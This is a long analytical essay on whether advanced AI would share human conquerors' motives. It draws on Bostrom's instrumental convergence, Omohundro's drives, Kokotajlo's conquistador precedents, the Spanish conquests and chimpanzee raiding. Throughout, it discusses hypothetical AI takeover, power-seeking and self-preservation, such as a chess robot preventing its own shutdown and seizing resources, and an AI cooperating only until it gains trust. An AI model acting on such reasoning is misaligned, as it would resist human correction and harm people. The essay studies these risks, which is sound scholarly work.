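# Would Advanced AI Have a Conqueror's Motives? Where the Comparison with Human Conquest Holds and Where It Fails

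## The comparison between conquest and AI, and what it has to show

Stronger human groups have repeatedly subjugated weaker ones, and humans have domesticated or exterminated many other animals. According to the conquest comparison, an artificial intelligence (AI) stronger than humanity would do the same to humans. Some writers make this argument in terms of species, with humans in the position that chimpanzees or gorillas are in now. Critics answer that conquerors had motives an AI would lack.

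As a list of premises the argument runs:

- Stronger human groups subjugated weaker ones.
- AI will be stronger than humanity.
- Whatever led the stronger groups to subjugate the weaker will also be present in AI.

The conclusion is that AI will subjugate humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker leaves out the premise about causes when he states the argument in order to reject it. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, his opponents look at what happened to animals and less technologically advanced societies and infer directly that the same will happen to everyone.

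Without that premise, the argument has a form that logicians have long distrusted. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, calls it "bare analogy": one thing has a property, a second thing resembles it in some respect, and so the second thing has the property too. Norton cites the logician George Joyce, who held in 1936 that such an inference is worth something only if a causal connection links the shared feature to the inferred one. Here the shared feature is superior strength and the inferred one is subjugation. Strength helped to cause the conquests, but it does not explain why the conquerors chose to attack, and many strong states have lived beside weak neighbours without conquering them. Something besides strength also caused the conquests, and the dispute is over whether AI will have it, or have something else that leads to the same result.

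### Being able to and wanting to

The comparison conflates two claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The capability claim is that an AI could overpower humanity if it tried. The motive claim is that an AI would want to do so, or would want something that leads it to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to support the capability claim. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took on an empire of several million, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo infers that a small force with a moderate lead in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and therefore that an AI would not need godlike powers to take over. This conclusion applies to a force that has already decided to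 conquer, as Cortés and Pizarro had, and their success is no evidence that an AI would make the same decision.

Pinker also doubts the capability claim. He writes that a superintelligent machine without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Part of his case was that the AI systems of the 2010s were idiot savants with little ability to handle problems outside their set-up, which is no longer true of the leading models. His point that computers depend on factories, power plants and imported materials has held up better.

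Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the two claims as separate premises. He breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. One step is that some AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. Another is that their combined efforts will permanently disempower humanity, leaving it unable to steer its own future. He put the probability of all six steps at roughly 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He stresses that both numbers are rough and subjective.

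Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight", and he does not rest his argument on it. Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He gives more weight to the objection that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that whether they will control enough of those aspects is a further question.

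### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with almost everything else a person might want.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated two theses that are central to most of the later debate. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational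 in some deep sense, yet he could still plan flawlessly around this indifference. An AI could likewise be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions (a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). The thesis covers which combinations are possible, not how likely developers are to end up with any particular goal.

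His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals, because achieving these raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest final goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made them, as long as it had nothing better to do and could check without sacrificing anything it cared about.

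Bostrom credits the underlying idea to *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) that appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will acquire certain "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, describes a robot that only wants to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so it would rate that outcome very low and act to prevent it. Space, time, matter and energy would all help it play more, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from other people. Omohundro predicts that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Later writers make the same point about survival with a robot that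 fetches coffee.

The chess robot example rests on an assumption about rationality. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Economists have a theorem that an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove such flaws in itself, and so to approach this ideal. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

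He also adds conditions that Omohundro's short talk leaves out. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it has no easy way to do so, or if it faces competitors of similar strength.

Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and this matters for the comparison with conquest. An evolved drive, such as the urge for rank or survival, is a motive that natural selection favored because it aided reproduction. An animal keeps feeling the urge after it stops being useful, whereas an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it serves something else. If Omohundro's robot learned that a better chess player would replace it, and it cared about chess being played but not about playing it personally, it would have no reason to resist. Bostrom similarly observes that software that can copy itself might care little about the survival of any one copy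 but a great deal about the survival of its goals.

More recent work groups most of the items on these lists under power, the ability to bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes one wants. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, for its own sake or as a means. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines convergence more exactly. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent whose final goals were picked at random, with no bias towards any outcome, would be more likely than not to pursue it when choosing its means rationally. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power meets this test, but thinks the claim may predict less than its defenders hope. Two other philosophers he discusses, Gallow and Thorstad, think nobody has yet made a good case for the claim.

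### What critics and safety writers both accept

"Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. He had made the point earlier, in a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Bostrom would agree, as he writes in his own paper that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reputation, injury or loyalty to a group.

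Pinker and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions from this shared premise. Pinker concludes that the wish to conquer is an accident of how one primate species evolved, and that a designed system could just as easily be selfless. Bostrom concludes that nobody can count on an intelligent machine to be kind, and that even one that cared only about the digits of pi would still have reason to take resources and remove threats. Neither conclusion follows from the orthogonality thesis alone, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. Bostrom's argument also requires instrumental convergence, while Pinker's requires it to be false, or at least weak.

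Pinker and Bostrom disagree about where the drive to amass resources comes from. Pinker lists "dominating rivals and amassing resources" together, as goals that natural selection bundled with human reasoning. On Bostrom's account, a desire to dominate would have to come from evolution or some other process that instils it, but almost any ambitious plan can provide a reason to amass resources. If he is right, an AI could take what people need to live without wanting to rule them.

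In some stories, a machine causes disaster by carrying out a badly worded order to the letter. Pinker replies that working out what a speaker meant is part of intelligence, so a brilliant AI would not wreck the world through a misunderstanding. This reply does not address indifference. Pinker himself separates intelligence from goals, so an AI could know exactly what its makers meant and not want it. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that it would have goals its designers did not intend and would reject.

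Critics of the comparison point to three differences. Natural selection gave conquerors competitive drives, but AI did not evolve by competing to reproduce. Conquerors wanted land and other people's physical labour, which AI would not necessarily want. Developers also shape AI with human writing and human training, whereas nobody shaped conquerors for the benefit of the people they conquered.

For today's language models, that shaping begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text, mostly written by humans. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

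### When an analogy counts as evidence

Most differences between two things don't weaken a comparison between them. Mary Hesse, whose work on scientific analogies Norton reviews, proposed in 1966 that a difference is damaging when it tends causally to prevent the conclusion. By that test, it doesn't matter that conquistadors wore steel armor and an AI would not. An AI's lack of an evolved urge to dominate might matter a great deal, if that urge drove conquest and nothing else in an AI could have the same effect. Safety writers argue that instrumental convergence could.

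Listing more similarities does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that the other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they circle the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749 had a similar form. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, then wrote "Let the experiment be made" to test his guess that pointed metal would attract both.

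An analogy can make an idea worth investigating without making it probable, and the encyclopedia advises keeping the two apart. The comparison with conquest easily justifies investigating the possibility of an AI takeover. To show that a takeover is probable, we would also need to know what caused the conquests and whether AI shares those causes.

Analogies can sway people whether or not they are evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, an alien, a brain and a nuclear weapon. It also cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most participants in both groups favoured law-and-order policies, but those who read the "virus" version gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

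Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that writers on AI risk rely far too heavily on such comparisons. He says an analogy can explain an unfamiliar concept, create a mental picture, or supply one case in a reference class, which is a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. Barnett thinks the first two uses are generally bad as arguments, though they may be good for teaching. The third can support a conclusion, but only if one searches for all the relevant cases rather than keeping only those that suit. For the conquest comparison, that would mean counting strong groups that left weak ones alone as well as empires.

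Barnett's main complaint is that people choose their examples selectively. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and dangerous when grown. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Chris Leong, a commenter on his essay, defended the chimpanzee as a corrective for people who think of AI as a child that will turn out well if its parents treat it well. Barnett replied that the chimpanzee shows only that appearances could deceive, and gives no reason to think they do. He seems right on that narrow point, because both animals only illustrate possible outcomes.

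Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI itself in place of analogies. Instrumental convergence is such an argument, since it can be stated and criticized without referring to conquest. If it holds, the history of conquest mainly illustrates it; otherwise, that history would have to support the claim about AI's motives on its own.

Another commenter, David Manheim, argued that Barnett's criticism also applied to Barnett's own forecast. Barnett had presented his forecast, that AI will grow up within human society, as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objected that calling it "straightforward" hides an intuition about which trends will continue and how, so the forecast is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". With an open analogy, he wrote, readers can at least see what the argument is. He added that people will always dispute which cases belong in a reference class,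 which is a real difficulty for Barnett's stricter standard. People who gave up analogies would therefore still have to defend their assumptions, although this doesn't make the chimpanzee a better guide than the retriever.

Leong suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI lies between the two. With the chimpanzee and the retriever, where AI lies depends largely on selection pressure, which is any process that copies some variants more than others because of how they behave. Breeders spent generations choosing retrievers partly for their behaviour towards people, which nobody did with chimpanzees.

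## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru: what the conquerors wanted

Steven Pinker argues against the conquest comparison in the Popular Science extract from *Enlightenment Now*, writing that there is no law of complex systems that intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors". He attributes human greed and dominance to natural selection, and thinks a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, ingenious creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. He later repeated the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, with "megalomaniacs" in place of "conquistadors".

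The conquistadors' motives are easier to check than those of megalomaniacs in general, because the conquistadors left contracts, lawsuits and letters home. If Pinker is right, the wish to dominate should explain most of what they did. If instrumental convergence is the better explanation, we should find that people with quite different aims had reason to choose conquest as a means to achieve them.

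### Who paid for the expeditions

The historian Matthew Restall calls the conquistadors "armed entrepreneurs". *Conquistadorial Entrepreneurship* (Grinder and Cooper, 2016) cites him among historians who reject the common picture of them as professional soldiers whom the king of Spain sent and paid. James Lockhart, another of these historians, found that the early conquistadors avoided the word "soldier" because it implied a salary, and with it a weak claim to the profits. They preferred *compañero*, or partner. Of the 47 founders of Panama whose trades Lockhart identified, only three had a military occupation. Most of the others were artisans, merchants and clerks.

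Cortés's expedition was a company of this kind. According to *Hernán Cortés y el asentamiento español en Nueva España (1519-1528)* (Grunberg, 2021), its members pooled what they had and expected to share the proceeds. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, supplied about a third of the cost, and a group of merchants advanced money for equipment. About 300 men joined at the start, selling everything they owned in Cuba to buy weapons. When Cortés reviewed his force on Cozumel, he had 508 soldiers, 109 sailors, 16 horses and ten bronze cannon, along with 200 Indians from Cuba and a number of free and enslaved Africans.

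Cortés was deep in debt. *Más una cuestión de análisis que de opinión* (Martínez Saldaña, 2021) reports that he borrowed 4,000 gold pesos in cash and another 4,000 in goods from merchants, pledging his estate and the labour of the Indians assigned to him. He had also made a secret bargain to get the command. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served under him, he promised the governor's secretary and the royal accountant a third each of his share of the gold, silver and jewels. The governor, Velázquez, made money from the expedition's supplies. Two of Cortés's envoys, who had strong reason to discredit Velázquez, testified that he sold the men wine at 100 gold castellanos a cask when it cost nine in Cuba.

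Francisco Pizarro had less to invest. *Pizarro* (Quintana, 2019), a modern edition of a nineteenth-century biography, describes him as one of the poorer residents of Panama after fourteen years of service. The priest Hernando de Luque put 20,000 gold pesos into the Peruvian venture, though the money may have belonged to other people. Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro could contribute only their work and experience. *Negocios y gobierno de los Pizarro del Peru* (Varón Gabai, 1994) describes a huge network of contributors to the full expedition, from powerful financial groups to individuals. The Crown gave the partners exclusive rights and helped them obtain firearms and horses. It also offered titles, incomes and tax exemptions, which would be worth something only if the partners found the riches they expected.

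### Gold and the people who mined it

The Crown took a fifth of any loot and let the conquerors divide the rest. Most of them got very little once the leaders and their favourites had taken their shares, according to a Macmillan history textbook. In Mexico the Spaniards had also lost much of the treasure of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Cortés needed another way to pay his men, who had come for "prestige and wealth", according to the reference series Country Studies. He used the Aztec tribute records, which he had already gone through, to share out towns among them.

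The grant he used was the encomienda, which entitled a Spaniard to tribute and labour from particular native communities. In return, the holder was supposed to keep order and encourage them to become Christians. *The successful conqueror* (2018) describes encomiendas as a "more basic and permanent reward" than shares of treasure. It reproduces a 1536 letter in which Melchor Verdugo, a conqueror who had settled in Peru, tells his mother in Ávila that he has a house and a very good encomienda, with "about eight or ten thousand vassals".

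Most conquerors in Peru received one encomienda, a grant of tribute and labour from a group of Indians. The Pizarro brothers took several each, and Varón Gabai estimates that Francisco alone assigned himself at least 25,000 tribute-payers between 1532 and 1541. The Indians in the brothers' grants grew coca, herded cattle and dug silver. Varón Gabai concludes that native labour and the country's resources were the conquest's largest long-term gain, ahead of the famous treasure. The Spaniards wanted the people at least as much as the land, unlike settlers elsewhere who wanted the land without its people.

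### What they wanted for its own sake

When a person's aims conflict, their choice can help distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. Someone who wants a thing only as a means will usually give it up when it gets in the way of the end it was meant to serve.

By this test, gold was a means. After Pizarro captured him, the Inca emperor Atahualpa offered as ransom one room of gold, stacked a little over eight feet high, and two rooms of silver. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* recounts that gold was one of the main materials of Inca art, and that Pizarro's men spent a month melting it down. They sent a few choice pieces to Spain. Bullion is easier to divide and spend, and men who wanted beautiful objects would have kept more of them.

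Cortés gave gold away when he could use it to buy something he wanted more. In 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico to arrest Cortés, with a force that Grunberg puts at four or five times the size of Cortés's own. Cortés sent presents of gold into the enemy camp, where Narváez was keeping all the treasure for himself. Díaz del Castillo (2004), in *Cortes Rallies His Small Army to Take Narvaez*, recalls that Cortés then promised 3,000 pesos to the first soldier to lay hands on Narváez, 2,000 to the second and 1,000 to the third. Cortés won with 266 men, and most of the defeated army joined him.

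Royal favour was largely a means too. Cortés had sailed in a hurry because the governor, Velázquez, was about to remove him from command, and by placing himself directly under the king he made the governor's supporters look like the rebels. Pizarro sent part of his Peruvian income to the king's secretary while asking for help in getting favours at court. When the Crown moved in the 1540s to restrict encomiendas, which gave the conquerors native labour, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt, putting that labour ahead of royal favour.

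Religion is harder to classify. Velázquez had instructed Cortés to convert the Indians, and the clergy who accompanied the conquerors gave them a justification for their actions. Varón Gabai notes that two of the religious orders in Peru also received large estates. Yet Cortés sometimes put conversion ahead of the campaign. At Cempoala, whose people were his first allies in Mexico, he and his men climbed the temple pyramid and threw down the idols while the townspeople threatened them. Grunberg judges that Cortés's faith almost wrecked the enterprise. The expedition's friar, Bartolomé de Olmedo, shared the goal of conversion but was the better strategist, and he repeatedly had to hold the conquistadors back, at least until the Aztec capital had fallen. For Cortés, then, conversion seems to have been partly a final goal.

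Rank seldom conflicted with wealth, so the test is less informative about rank. In his letter, Verdugo sounds like a man who enjoyed having vassals. Varón Gabai, however, doubts the common view that conquistadors dreamed of becoming feudal lords. The early encomiendas came in small, scattered pieces that could not have made a lordship on the Spanish model, and their holders seem to have planned to collect tribute, invest it, and enjoy the money in Spain or in a colonial city. Hernando Pizarro, another of the brothers, fought for decades to keep the family's Peruvian income and did not try to interfere in Peruvian politics, though he spent many of those years imprisoned in a Spanish castle and may have had little choice. In *The Men of Cajamarca*, a study of the men who captured Atahualpa, Lockhart similarly portrays conquerors who acted more from "pragmatic self-interest" than from love of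 adventure.

### Conquest without the appetite for rank

If nobody on these expeditions had cared about rank, most of the other motives would have remained. Cortés would still have owed money to merchants in Cuba, and men who had sold their belongings would still have faced ruin if they came back with nothing. The devout would still have wanted converts, and an income from the labour of several thousand people would still have been attractive for what it could buy.

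It is less clear that someone with these motives would have chosen conquest, because there were easier ways to get gold. Earlier in 1518 Velázquez had sent his nephew Juan de Grijalva to the same coast to barter for it. The Aztec emperor Montezuma later sent Cortés rich presents, hoping he would leave, but they made the Spaniards more determined to go on. Someone who wanted to clear his debts and live comfortably might have taken the presents and gone home, if he could have made his peace with the governor. Cortés had not needed Mexico to live comfortably, because he had held encomiendas in the Caribbean since 1509.

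But no native ruler was offering to sell permanent control of other people's labour on that scale. Conquest was the best option for a man who wanted as much income as possible and expected to win. Much therefore depends on whether there was a limit to what the conquerors wanted. People often keep wanting more money because they compare themselves with their neighbours, and Pinker has a point that without the desire for rank, many conquistadors might have settled for less.

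But desires for things other than rank can also be open-ended. A missionary always has more souls to save, and Omohundro's chess robot could always use more matter and energy, even though it has no interest in status. The example of the conquistadors therefore gives some support to Pinker's account of human greed, but very little to the idea that an agent without that greed would be content with what it had.

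The war in Mexico also attracted supporters with different goals. The merchants wanted their loans repaid, and the Crown wanted its fifth of the spoils. The Tlaxcalans, a confederation that had long fought off Aztec attacks, wanted revenge. They fought the Spaniards four times before deciding, by Grunberg's account, that men who could beat them could also beat the Aztecs. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this pattern, in which one course of action serves many final goals. But the evidence is weak, because all these people had whatever drives evolution gives to humans, and there are no conquerors without those drives to compare them with.

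### How so few could win

Kokotajlo takes the wish to conquer as given and asks how such small forces succeeded. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, facing 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Pizarro and his men promised Atahualpa peace, then ambushed and seized him at their meeting.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although his enemies had more cannon in several battles.

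Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks experience had also given the invaders an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for more than a century. An AI with a modest advantage of the same sort might not need any new physical technology. Kokotajlo imagines humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

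Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and setting off a civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Barnett argued that a society that has lost most of its people may stop functioning because its chain of command collapses. If so, epidemics explain the conquests better than cunning does.

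Kokotajlo answered that the defenders would have vastly outnumbered the invaders even after losing 90 per cent of their people, and that Afonso won without help from plague or civil war. He at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best reply, but an incomplete one. Taking ports is easier than taking an empire, and Afonso's victories don't show how Pizarro would have fared against a healthy and united Peru.

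The role of native allies makes it hard to describe the Spanish conquests as victories by tiny forces. By Kokotajlo's own figures, at most about one in eighty of the attackers at Tenochtitlan was Spanish. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects "a civil war between natives". *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review essay, criticizes scholars for spending five centuries on the misleading question of how a small group of Spaniards did it. *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025) credits the Indigenous allies with "decisive contributions".

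Kokotajlo treats the alliances as part of the conquerors' skill, and the Spaniards did eventually break their treaties and rule their former partners. His argument still holds if the alliances are counted this way, but it becomes an argument about a small group that wins by recruiting a large one. Pinker's remark that an AI could do little without human cooperation would then be true but less comforting than he intended, because Cortés also could have done little without the Tlaxcalans' cooperation, and he got it.

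All of this concerns the capability claim. The study's only hint about motive concerns how goals affect the extent of a conquest. Afonso planned to control trade, for which ports were enough, and he did not try to take over the empires behind them.

### Powers that held back

Theorists of international politics disagree about whether states seek power by nature or because of their circumstances, but either way some states have passed up conquests that looked feasible.

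Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions through the Indian Ocean for the Ming dynasty. The first carried more than 27,000 men, compared with the 617 soldiers and sailors Cortés mustered at Cozumel. Later expeditions reached East Africa, but China founded no overseas empire and eventually stopped the voyages.

The Ming court was willing to use force abroad. Zheng He's troops captured a ruler in Sri Lanka and took him to China, and Ming armies occupied Vietnam for twenty years in the same period. The historian Edward Dreyer reads Zheng He's voyages as displays of force, meant to make foreign rulers acknowledge the emperor's supremacy. Geoff Wade goes further and sees them as an early form of colonialism. Historians usually attribute the end of the voyages to their cost, the hostility of civil officials and the Mongol threat on the northern frontier.

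An AI might share some of these restraints. It too could find that an expedition would take too many resources, or have more urgent uses for them, although what deters a weak agent may not deter a stronger one. On Dreyer's reading, the emperor's desire for rank also gave him less need to take foreign land, because foreign rulers could satisfy him by sending tribute and acknowledging his superiority. Acknowledging an AI's superiority would not satisfy it if it cared nothing for rank. If it wanted others' resources, it would have to take them or trade for them.

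The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or to impose its rule on the world. Some people urged it to try something close to this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

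The United States held back partly because it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in reply. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so the decision seemed less urgent. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives more weight to a growing moral aversion to nuclear weapons, which President Truman shared. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has documented how seriously some American officers and officials nevertheless considered preventive war around the time the monopoly ended.

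Pinker would stress the role of norms. He similarly argues that rich democracies have long had the technology to put a monitored camera in every bar and bedroom, but have not done it, because governments lack the will and citizens would not put up with it. If he is right, norms and institutions can restrain people who still have all their evolved drives, which counts against simply assuming that the strong will subjugate the weak.

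The same norms would not necessarily restrain an AI. The shortage of bombs held Truman back only while it lasted. He also depended on voters, allies and bomber crews, any of whom might have refused to support an unprovoked attack. An AI that could run many copies of itself might need fewer willing helpers. An aversion to killing civilians would restrain an AI only if its training had produced that aversion. Waiting also allowed a rival to build the same weapon, which was foreseeable. An agent that cared only about keeping its lead would have seen this as a reason to attack early, as some of Truman's contemporaries did.

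## Chimpanzees, orangutans and the claim that domination is an evolved drive

Pinker's harmless creature, the shmoo, comes from a comic strip. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar argument with real animals. They think the fear of an AI takeover comes from confusing intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance.

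LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Like horns or sharp claws, it is useful to an animal that wants to dominate others but does not create that desire. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Among the ancestors of humans, who were often violent primates, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, so people are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and never needed a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador conclude that the intelligence of these systems can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

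LeCun and Zador point out that clever animals differ in how much they care about dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

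The elephants are a better example than the orangutans. Males and females of one species presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain why only the males fight for rank. The orangutans are weaker evidence because an animal that lives alone has few chances to dominate others. *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016), by the political scientists Johnson and Thayer, also says that all the great apes, including orangutans, have strong dominance hierarchies.

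Even if LeCun and Zador are right about both animals, they have shown only that intelligence can exist without the wish to dominate, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already allows. Their argument leaves open whether an intelligent agent without that wish might have some other reason to take control, which was Stuart Russell's objection when he debated them in 2019.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, returned to the subject on social media in 2023. He wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI became more intelligent, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, he argued, and orangutans lack it because they are not social. He expected people to design AI to resemble a politician's aide who is smarter than the boss but does not want the boss's job.

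One published reply objected that LeCun had simply assumed there would be no conflict between AI and humans. If a system's goals differ from people's, the two can clash whether or not the system wants to dominate. The reply added that a system might cooperate only while doing so won it trust and resources, and that dictators have often started out as subordinates. The main objection seems right. In 2019 LeCun was describing a drive that AI lacks because it did not evolve. His 2023 prediction depends on what designers will manage to build, and the behavior of orangutans is not evidence about that.

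### What the raiders gain

Chimpanzees have the drive that LeCun describes, and researchers have watched them act on it for decades. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and from four communities of bonobos, a separate species just as closely related to humans, observed for a combined 92 years. The chimpanzee records contained 152 killings, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 from evidence and suspected another 53.

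The study compared two explanations for the killings. Some anthropologists regard them as a by-product of human interference, such as clearing forest or feeding the animals. Others think killing is an evolved tactic that gains the killers territory, food or mates. Wilson and colleagues tested 16 statistical models of why some communities killed more than others. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model based on human interference. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site in Uganda where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou, the site people had altered most. Including the suspected cases shifts the estimates somewhat. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson still defended the human-impact explanation in a 2023 book.

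Observers saw or inferred 99 killings, and in 62 of them the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet their neighbours and could attack their own companions any day. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers. In the 30 attacks between communities for which observers knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one.

A 2010 paper by John Mitani and his colleagues, summarised in ScienceBlog's *Why chimpanzees attack and kill each other*, reports that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 outsiders in a decade, as many as 13 of them from a single neighbouring group. In 2009 the community moved into the land where many of the victims had lived, and its territory grew by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent. Ngogo had an unusual advantage in size, with more than 150 chimpanzees, about three times as many as communities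 studied elsewhere.

Mitani's group could not yet tell whether the extra land led to more offspring. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, found that it probably did. Ngogo females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. The proportion of trees in fruit did not rise, so a run of good fruit crops is unlikely to explain the change. The infants may also have been safer because there were fewer hostile neighbours to kill them. Although the study covers only one expansion by one community, it is direct evidence that killing neighbours can increase the number of surviving offspring, which is what natural selection acts on.

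### Attacking when it is cheap

In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999), the primatologist Richard Wrangham explains such attacks with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. He proposes that they occur when neighbouring groups are hostile and one party is so much stronger that it can attack another with impunity. Such imbalances often arise among chimpanzees because a community splits up during the day into small parties whose members come and go. A patrol of nine males can therefore run into a neighbour who is alone.

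Wrangham (2004), in *Killer species*, reports that the chimpanzees' behaviour depends heavily on numbers. Males who hear strangers nearby advance if their own party is large, and otherwise retreat towards the middle of their territory. If two evenly matched parties meet at close range, they charge about screaming, sometimes for 45 minutes, and the one with fewer males generally withdraws. When several males catch a lone rival, they hold him down by the hands and feet and injure him at will, and they are unlikely to get even a scratch. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* reports that chimpanzees also stop on hills near the border, where they can detect rivals before deciding whether to go on.

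However, Watts and Mitani point out in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* (2001) that patrols take time and energy and carry some risk, even though males tend to attack only when they greatly outnumber their targets.

More recent events at Ngogo are harder to explain by numbers alone. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the community began to polarise in 2015 and had split into two groups by 2018. Members of one group then attacked the other 24 times, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), the attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members to the other's 107.

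This does not refute Wrangham's hypothesis, which is about the parties that meet, because a smaller community can still send out the larger party. But the imbalance of power does not explain why the two groups became enemies. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that Sandel suspects causes including the community's large size, competition over food and mates, changes of alpha male, and the deaths of adults who had linked the two sides. The hostility that Wrangham's hypothesis requires developed within a few years between chimpanzees that had shared a territory.

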